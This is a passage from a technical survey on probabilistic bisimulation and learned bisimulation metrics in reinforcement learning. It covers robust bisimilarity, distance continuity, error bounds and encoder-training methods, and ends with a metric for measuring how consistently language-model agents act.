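Fatmi and colleagues therefore call two states robustly bisimilar if we can pair their runs so that they are certain to reach the very same state without first showing a difference. From then on, any error in the probabilities affects both runs equally, so we can keep them identical. The robots on the landing fail this test. With $\varepsilon=0$ they look alike forever, but they stay in separate states, so an error can affect one without affecting the other.

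The algorithm for finding robustly bisimilar pairs starts with the ordinary bisimulation classes. It searches backwards from pairs of identical states and discards every pair that can't reach an identical pair while staying within the current classes. It then removes pairs that would stop the relation from being an equivalence, runs partition refinement again, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The running time grows at most as the sixth power of the number of states.

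The tests covered 170 models, mostly standard benchmarks for verification software. The algorithm for robust bisimulation finished in under a minute on 152 of them and ran out of memory on ten. On most types of model it merged the same states as ordinary bisimulation, but on a few the results differed enormously. Ordinary bisimulation reduced a model of Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication, from 111,294 states to 81. Robust bisimulation left 38,770 and took 49 minutes. About a third of ordinary bisimulation's reduction of that model is therefore unsafe if the probabilities are only approximate and the analysis concerns unlimited runs.

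*On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, June 2026) proves that bisimilar states are robustly bisimilar exactly when small enough errors can produce only small distances. The definition is therefore not too strict, which was still uncertain in 2025. If two paired runs may never merge, they can end up circulating among pairs of states that are bisimilar but not identical. The proof gives each state a tiny extra chance, which varies between states, of moving to a state with a different label. The circulating runs then show a difference with a probability that doesn't vanish as these extra chances shrink.

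The result extends to states that already differ. A distance $d$ is continuous exactly when the runs can be paired so that they merge with probability $1-d$, which means every run either merges or shows a difference. In one of the paper's examples, two states are both at distance 0.05 from a third. Under a small change in the probabilities, one distance rises gradually and the other jumps to 1, so the original distance alone isn't enough to predict a jump.

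Checking continuity also takes polynomial time, and on most benchmarks it was faster than computing the distances. Computing the distances limited the tests to small models. In one model with 143 states, computing the distances took 156 seconds and checking continuity took 253. Only 23 per cent of pairs in that model had a continuous distance.

We can't tell from continuity alone how small an error has to be. If the robots leave the room with probability $p=0.001$, their distance is continuous, but an error of 0.001 raises it to 0.5.

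When the chains induced by two policies are placed side by side, they have no states in common, so in an endless task no two policies are robustly bisimilar, not even a policy and its exact copy. This is reasonable if we estimate each chain separately, because the errors may differ, but too pessimistic if both policies act in one shared model of the environment, since an error in that model affects a policy and its copy equally. If every run is certain to end, we can give both chains the same final state, and bisimilar policies are then robustly bisimilar too.

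### Bounds for runs of limited length

Another way to avoid the jump is to limit the length of the run. Bian and Abate, in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, use an approximate bisimulation that tolerates an error of $\varepsilon$ at each step. Related states must have the same label. If one of them enters any given set of states next with probability $p$, the other must enter states related to that set with probability at least $p - \varepsilon$.

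This lets us pair the next moves so that they lead to related states with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. As in Yu's proof for controllers, the total variation distance between the records after $k$ steps is then at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k\le k\varepsilon.$$

Yu compared action probabilities after identical histories, but here the two chains can have different states and memories. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $k=100$, the bound is again 0.63. Bian and Abate prove that no smaller bound holds in general, and the robots on the landing reach it exactly.

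If a fair coin decides which of two policies runs, an observer's best guess from one recording is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$, where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over recordings. At a distance of 0.63, that is about 82 per cent.

Bian and Abate warn that under a looser version of the definition, used in other work, the difference can reach 1 within two steps however small $\varepsilon$ is. That version compares only the probabilities of entering sets that contain every state related to any of their members. For example, an alarm might sound in each of 101 rooms, numbered 0 to 100, with a probability equal to the room number in per cent. The probabilities in neighbouring rooms differ by only 0.01, so we may relate those rooms. Any permitted set that contains room 0 must also contain room 1, then room 2, and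 so on up to room 100. An agent that enters room 0 and another that enters room 100 pass the looser test, although the alarm never sounds for the first and always sounds for the second.

The bound also limits the error in a comparison based on estimated chains. Suppose every estimated transition distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one in total variation. Each state is then approximately bisimilar to its estimated copy, so each policy's estimated trajectory distribution over $k$ steps is off by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. The estimated distance between two policies is off by at most twice that. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 100 steps, the error in the distance is at most 0.19. For a state with two equally likely successors, estimating the transition distribution this accurately takes about a million visits.

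### What simulation runs alone can show

Sometimes no model is available, and an observer can only run each system repeatedly, recording each run for as long as they like. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Distances between Markov Chains*, studied which distances such an observer can estimate. They also let the observer know a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition. This deals with the staircase, because a possible fall will then show up in enough runs.

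Daca and colleagues proved that no procedure that is certain to stop can reliably estimate the total variation distance between unlimited runs, even roughly. Given two fair coins, such a procedure must at some point stop and report a distance near 0. If we replace one of them with a coin whose bias is small enough, the tosses seen by that point will look almost the same, so the procedure will usually give the same answer, but the true distance is now 1. Estimation becomes possible if the observer knows that the probabilities have limited precision, for example that they are all whole percentages, because the bias then can't be arbitrarily small.

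The observer can also estimate a weaker quantity, the trace distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the systems give to any single finite sequence. For a fair coin and one that lands on tails 51 per cent of the time, it is about 0.01. But the trace distance can be small even when the systems differ greatly, if the difference is spread over many sequences. Suppose two agents each make 20 turns at random, except that one chooses its last turn to make the number of left turns even and the other to make it odd. No complete recording could have come from both agents, so the total variation distance is 1. The trace distance is only about 0.000002, because that is the probability of each complete sequence an agent can produce.

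It is easier to show from recorded runs that two policies differ than that they match. If a classifier correctly guesses which of two policies made a new recording 70 per cent of the time, the formula for the best guess implies a total variation distance of at least 0.4, apart from sampling error. The bisimilarity distance must be at least as large. A classifier that does no better than chance proves little, since a simple one would fail to distinguish the agents with even and odd numbers of left turns.

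Runs can never provide the missing upper bound for bisimilarity, because E and L produce the same recordings but are 0.5 apart. Daca and colleagues note that measuring distances of this kind requires saving a system partway through a run and restarting it, as in a copying test.

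## How well learned bisimulation distances work

When each observation is a camera image, there are too many pairs of states for exact methods, so researchers train neural networks to estimate the distances from recorded steps. Most want the distances to help an agent learn faster. If two images that differ only in their backgrounds are at distance zero, the agent can treat them as the same state. Researchers therefore tend to judge a learned distance by how well the agent performs, even though an agent can perform well with an inaccurate distance.

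### Training an encoder to reproduce distances

The usual method trains an encoder $\phi$, a network that turns an observation $x$ into a list of numbers from which the policy chooses its actions. The aim is for the distance between two encodings, $\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|$, to equal the on-policy bisimulation distance between the two observations. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw two recorded steps at random, with observations $x_1$ and $x_2$ and rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$.
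2. Estimate the distance $D$ between the two distributions of next encodings.
3. Compute the target $y=|r_1-r_2|+\gamma D$.
4. Adjust the encoder to reduce the error $\big(\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|-y\big)^2$.

The estimate $D$ uses the encoder's current distances, so training resembles applying the metric's formula repeatedly, but to random pairs of states instead of all pairs.

The second step is difficult because the Kantorovich distance depends on whole distributions, while a recording contains only one next observation for each step. Amy Zhang, Rowan McAllister and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced a method called Deep Bisimulation for Control. It trains a second network to predict a Gaussian distribution of next encodings, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$. For such distributions, a relative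 of the Kantorovich distance called Wasserstein-2 has a simple formula:

$$D=\sqrt{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\|\sigma_1-\sigma_2\|^2}.$$

MICo (matching under independent couplings), which Castro and three colleagues also introduced in 2021, needs no prediction. It uses the current distance between the encodings of the two recorded next observations as $D$. On average, this treats the two next states as independent draws. Independent draws usually don't minimize the expected distance between the next states, so the MICo distance is at least as large as the on-policy metric, and it still bounds differences in value.

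Independent draws can also put a state at a positive distance from itself. In the hall with three doors, policy B tosses a coin to choose between the rooms that give 0 and 2 points per step, which are 20 apart when $\gamma=0.9$. Two independent runs of B end in different rooms half the time, so the MICo distance from B's starting state to itself is

$$0.9\times0.5\times20=9.$$

Policy A, which always enters the room that gives 1 point, is also at distance 9 from B. Under MICo, B is therefore as far from an exact copy of itself as from a different policy. In SimSR (2022), a later method, the distance depends only on the angle between two encodings, so every encoding is at distance zero from itself. However, SimSR's targets still come from independent draws.

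### Encodings that collapse or explode

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, identified two ways in which Deep Bisimulation for Control can fail. One is collapse, in which the encoder maps every observation to the same point. Suppose an agent in a maze has never reached the goal, so all its recorded rewards are zero. A collapsed encoder then has no training error, because all the distances and targets are zero. The agent can no longer tell a corridor from a fork, which makes the goal harder to find.

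Better estimates wouldn't solve this, because the exact on-policy metric is also zero everywhere if the policy never earns a reward. The all-action metric would still give some pairs of states a nonzero distance, since some sequence of actions leads to the goal.

Rare rewards cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose that everything is deterministic and that the agent visits states with stable frequencies. Let $m_d$ be the average distance between two randomly chosen visits, and $m_r$ the average difference in reward. Averaging the metric's formula gives

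$$m_d=m_r+\gamma\,m_d,$$

so with $\gamma=0.9$ the average distance is ten times the average difference in reward. If one visit in 1,000 earns a point, the average difference in reward is about 0.002 and the average distance about 0.02, on a scale that goes up to 10.

The opposite failure is that distances keep growing. Suppose two observations have the same reward, and the prediction network puts their next encodings 1.2 times as far apart as their current ones. The target is then $0.9\times1.2=1.08$ times the current distance, so the distance grows by 8 per cent each time the encoder matches its target. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong kept all real and predicted encodings inside a ball of the corresponding diameter to stop distances from exceeding the maximum of 10.

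One method for preventing collapse gives the agent an extra reward for reaching situations that a network predicts badly. It also trains the encoder so that another network can infer the agent's action from two successive encodings. Both changes make the encoder keep information before the agent has found any ordinary reward. But the training targets for the distances then include the extra reward, so the distances no longer measure differences in the original reward alone.

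One test was a pole-balancing task that gave a reward only within 1 per cent of the usual range of angles. Deep Bisimulation for Control performed poorly, and its encodings exploded. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method that uses no bisimulation distance, solved the task but failed when many random numbers were added to the observations. The agent with limited encodings and the extra reward succeeded in both versions.

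Learning from a fixed set of recordings adds another difficulty. Hongyu Zang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-Based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, traced poor results to transitions missing from the data. Suppose one corridor leads to a room that gives a point at every step, another leads to a room that gives nothing, and the recordings stop just before the rooms. With $\gamma=0.9$, the true distance between the last recorded states is 9 if their own rewards are equal. An encoder could put them at distance zero without contradicting any recorded step. The error spreads backwards, since the targets for earlier states depend on these distances. Zang and colleagues proposed a training loss that is less prone to overfitting incomplete data, and a rescaling of the rewards to prevent collapse.

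### How much the distances contribute

Most methods that learn a distance also change other parts of training, so their scores alone don't show whether the distance helps. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) separated the distance's effect from those of the other changes on 34 tasks in which an agent moves a simulated body, such as a walker or a robot finger. The agent received measurements such as joint angles in 20 tasks and images in the other 14.

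They added distractors to both kinds of task. In tasks with measurements, they added up to 128 random numbers to each observation, and in some tests they mixed these with the real measurements. In tasks with images, they replaced the background with photographs, videos or random pixels. Altogether they used 370 combinations of task and distractor.

They compared five methods that learn a distance with two that don't, Soft Actor-Critic and DeepMDP. DeepMDP trains its encoder to predict the reward and the next encoding. The remaining new method, RAP, corrects the targets for the randomness of sampled rewards. The table shows average scores over six of the tasks with measurements, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in each encoding to a standard range.

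| Method | Learns a distance | Trains encoder to predict next encoding | Score | Score with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| Deep Bisimulation for Control | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| The same with limited encodings | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

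DeepMDP doesn't learn a distance, but with layer normalisation it performs as well as SimSR. Adding layer normalisation to SimSR made no difference, perhaps because SimSR already fixes the length of its encodings. SimSR's performance dropped sharply when Luo and colleagues stopped training its encoder to predict the next encoding.

Deep Bisimulation for Control is close to DeepMDP with a distance loss added, and it scored lower than DeepMDP both with and without normalisation. The distance loss seems to have lowered its scores in these tasks, which counts against training an encoder with distances. The results do not count against using bisimulation to decide what an encoder should keep, because DeepMDP's two predictions correspond to the two conditions in the definition of bisimulation, matching rewards and matching transitions.

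Across the benchmark, SimSR did best on most tasks with measurements and RAP on most tasks with images, while Deep Bisimulation for Control did worst. Grey videos, the distractor that most earlier studies used, made the tasks barely harder than a plain background did. Good scores with grey videos are therefore weak evidence that an encoder filters out distractions.

Luo and colleagues also tested the encoders directly. Let $d_+$ be the average distance between encodings of the same task state with different distractors, and $d_-$ the average distance between encodings of randomly chosen observations. Their denoising factor is

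$$\frac{d_--d_+}{d_-+d_+}.$$

It is 1 if distractors never affect the encoding, and 0 if changing the distractor moves the encoding as far as changing to a random observation. If $d_+=1$ and $d_-=3$, for example, it is 0.5.

To isolate the effect of the distances, they let a Soft Actor-Critic agent collect data and trained a separate encoder on these data using only the distance loss. This encoder filtered out some of the noise, but less than one trained only to predict its own next encoding. Combining the two losses generally brought no further improvement. MICo's denoising factor was particularly low, as we would expect, because MICo can assign a positive distance between a state and itself.

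Distractors can affect even a perfect on-policy metric, because the policy may respond to them. Suppose an agent can take 0.9 points now or 1 point a step later, which are worth the same when $\gamma=0.9$. If it takes the early reward when the wall is red and the late one when the wall is white, its policy is optimal, but the on-policy distance between the two situations is $0.9+0.9\times1=1.8$.

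### A revised metric

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, objected to the averaging in the on-policy metric, which hides the difference between a state where the policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability and one where it always earns 0.5. They therefore replaced the difference between average rewards with the average difference,

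$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,b\sim\pi(\cdot\mid t)}\big|r(s,a)-r(t,b)\big|,$$

where the two actions are independent draws.

This makes the difference in reward between those two states 0.5 instead of 0. But the difference between the first state and a copy of itself is also 0.5, because two independent draws from 0 and 1 differ half the time. The revised metric therefore has the same weakness as MICo. A Kantorovich distance between the reward distributions would give 0.5 for the two different states and 0 for the first state and its copy.

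Zhang and colleagues also encode each action together with its state, and they learn a weight $c$ during training. Their metric multiplies the distance between next states by $c$ and the difference in reward by $1-c$. In some tasks $c$ started at 0.5 and fell. With $c$ that low, the metric discounts the future more heavily than the agent does, so it may no longer bound differences in value.

They tested the changes on nine tasks with images, adding each distance method to a learner called DrQ-v2. These are the average scores:

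| Learner | Original distance | Revised distance |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 with MICo | 298 | 527 |
| DrQ-v2 with SimSR | 311 | 513 |
| DrQ-v2 alone | 401 | – |

Adding either original distance, MICo or SimSR, made DrQ-v2 worse on seven of the nine tasks. Adding the revised MICo distance improved it on eight tasks, and the revised SimSR distance improved it on all nine. TACO, which uses no bisimulation distance, averaged 560.

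The new definition of the reward difference may explain little of this improvement. According to Luo and colleagues, MICo and SimSR already compute their targets from differences between sampled rewards, which average to much the same quantity. The action encodings and the adjustable weight are more likely causes, and removing either one usually lowered the scores.

### Learning the relation instead of a distance

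In November 2026, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, dropped the distance altogether. Their method, VIBES, trains an encoder to group histories of observations and actions into a bisimulation. If $z$ is the current encoding, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward and $z'$ the next encoding, each step contributes

$$\log\frac{\hat p(z'\mid z,a)}{q(z'\mid\text{history},a)}+\log\hat p(r\mid z,a)$$

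to the quantity that training maximises.

The model $\hat p$ predicts the next encoding from the current one alone, while a second network $q$ also receives the full history. If the encoder has discarded something that would help this prediction, $q$ predicts better than $\hat p$, and the first term is negative on average. The term reaches zero only if the history adds no predictive information to the encoding. Freed and colleagues proved that if perfect predictions are possible and the data cover all histories and actions, the best encoders group histories into a bisimulation.

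An encoder that keeps every detail also satisfies these conditions, just as the grouping that puts every state in its own class does. VIBES therefore limits how much an encoding can hold by fixing its length and adding a little noise. The proof doesn't show that this limit removes distractors, and the noise rules out perfect predictions.

The main test used six tasks with background videos, changing body colours and a moving camera. VIBES scored 701 on average, compared with 68 for Deep Bisimulation for Control and 599 for HRSSM, a newer method based on bisimulation. Without the rival network, VIBES still scored 606, so most of its lead over Deep Bisimulation for Control comes from other parts of the design. When Freed and colleagues trained the encoder to reconstruct the images instead, the score fell to 417.

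A second November paper, *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026), applies the definition to skills, which are policies that run for several steps, such as walking to the next corner. Two histories match if the same skills are available after both, and each skill has the same expected reward and the same discounted probability of ending in any given class, even if what happens during the skill differs.

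Huang and colleagues proved that joining skills into longer ones never requires a finer grouping of histories. If two histories match under every short skill, they lead to matching histories after the first skill, and these match under the second. In a maze with a four-legged robot, encoders trained with longer skills kept the robot's position and dropped details of its joints. A network could recover the position more accurately from 56 bits of encoding with 20-step skills than from 121 bits with five-step skills.

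The method succeeded in an average of 60.0 per cent of runs across six navigation and manipulation tasks, second to HIQL at 71.3 per cent. However, grouping by skills ignores some differences between policies. Two robots that pass a table on different sides are equivalent under this definition if they earn the same expected reward and arrive in matching situations at the same time.

### Better control does not show that distances are accurate

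Freed and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the method with better encodings did not get a higher control score. A robot arm had to lift a cube in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. For each image, they found the five others with the nearest encodings. With VIBES, 8 per cent of these neighbours had the same background as the original, compared with 41 per cent for DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing images. Yet DreamerV3 scored 607 and VIBES 562, a difference that was not statistically significant. DreamerV3 used about three times as many parameters, so it may have had enough capacity to encode both the background and the information needed for the task.

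An agent can therefore perform well with encodings that depend heavily on irrelevant details. It can also benefit from an inaccurate distance, for instance if the extra training stabilises the encoder. The denoising factor is more direct evidence, but it only tests pairs of observations that should be at distance zero, so an encoder could score perfectly and still get every other distance wrong.

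Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong checked the size of their learned distances. In the pole-balancing task, the ratio of the average distance to the average difference in reward approached the value their formula predicts. But an average can be right even if the individual distances are wrong. A stronger test would compute the exact metric in an environment small enough to allow it, then compare the exact and learned distances for each pair of states.

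None of these experiments compared two policies. An encoder that receives only observations encodes an observation the same way whichever policy is acting, so it would put policies A and B at distance zero in the hall. To compare them, the encoder would also have to receive the acting policy's identity and memory contents as input, and train on runs of both policies. Even then, a small learned distance would not prove that two policies are equivalent, because the estimate could be wrong or the true distance could be small but not zero.

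### Measuring whether a language-model agent agrees with itself

An agent built on a language model may cancel a booking in one run and change it in another, even when both runs start with the same request. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (October 2026), researchers at the software company SAP adapted MICo to measure this inconsistency. They call their measure Recursive Semantic Divergence (RSD).

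The state is the history of everything the agent has received and done. Instead of a difference in reward, RSD uses a disagreement score $\delta$ between the actions in two runs. The score is 0 if each action implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. For histories $s$ and $t$, with next actions $a$ and $b$ and next histories $s'$ and $t'$, the distance satisfies

$$U(s,t)=\mathbb E[\delta(a,b)]+\gamma\,\mathbb E[U(s',t')].$$

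RSD is the distance $U(s,s)$ from a history to itself. It equals the expected discounted sum of disagreements between two independent runs from that history. MICo's positive self-distance is a drawback for comparing states, but it is what the researchers want to measure. With their discount factor of 0.8, RSD ranges from 0 to 5.

A low RSD implies that the agent has a dominant next action. Suppose the possible actions are grouped into classes with the same meaning, and class $i$ has probability $p_i$. Two runs choose different classes with probability $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, and each such difference adds at least 0.5 to the RSD. The largest $p_i$ is at least $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is at least $1-2U(s,s)$. An RSD of 0.1 therefore means one class has a probability of at least 80 per cent.

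RSD compares the two runs turn by turn. If the agent books a hotel and then a flight in one run, and the same flight and then the same hotel in the other, both turns count as contradictions. An agent that always fails in the same way has an RSD of zero.

The researchers recorded repeated runs of each task and had the language model GPT-4.1 score the disagreements. They then trained a small network to estimate the distance from a numerical summary of the history, so that the network can score a new history without further runs. GPT-4.1's judgements agreed with a manual check on 29 of 30 pairs of actions.

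The researchers then trained agents, rewarding them only for lower RSD. They used the benchmarks τ²-bench, where agents handle airline customers' requests, and ToolSandbox, where agents do general tasks such as managing a calendar. For each task, they ran the agent eight times and divided the standard deviation of its progress scores by their mean. The table gives the change in this ratio for four versions of the language model Qwen, with sizes in billions of parameters.

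| Model | τ²-bench | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | −30.9% | −50.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | +14.2% | −26.8% |
| Qwen-3.5, 4 billion | −20.0% | −10.8% |
| Qwen-3.5, 9 billion | −10.8% | −2.6% |

Variation fell in seven of the eight settings, and the agents' average final progress improved in all eight. The two largest reductions in variation came with the smallest model.

The ratio also falls if the mean rises while the spread of the runs stays the same. For the smallest model on τ²-bench, the mean score rose from 0.200 to 0.274, which alone would cut the ratio by about 27 per cent, most of the 30.9 per cent reduction. This estimate is rough because the ratio was calculated separately for each task. On ToolSandbox the same calculation gives only about 20 per cent, so the spread there must have fallen considerably. Ordinary training on successful runs reduced the smallest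 model's variation on τ²-bench by 28.0 per cent, almost as much as training with RSD.

The researchers also measured RSD directly for the 7-billion-parameter model by having GPT-4.1 compare its runs after training. RSD fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but hardly changed on τ²-bench, going from 0.873 to 0.875. Training to reduce the estimated RSD therefore did not make the model's actions more consistent on τ²-bench.

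RSD compares an agent with itself, so comparing two agents would require changes. The network would need to know which agent produced each run, because two agents can share a history and still act differently afterwards. We would also have to allow for each agent's own randomness, or an agent would be at a positive distance from its exact copy. One way is to subtract the average of the two self-distances:

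$$U(A,B)-\tfrac12\big(U(A,A)+U(B,B)\big).$$

This correction puts every agent at distance zero from its copy, but it can also give zero for agents that behave differently. Suppose one agent tosses a coin once to choose between two contradictory actions and repeats that action at every turn, while another tosses a coin at every turn. The actions in two runs disagree with probability 0.5 at every turn, whether the runs come from the same agent or from different ones, so all three distances are 2.5. The corrected distance between the two agents is therefore zero, although the first never changes its action during a run and the second often does.
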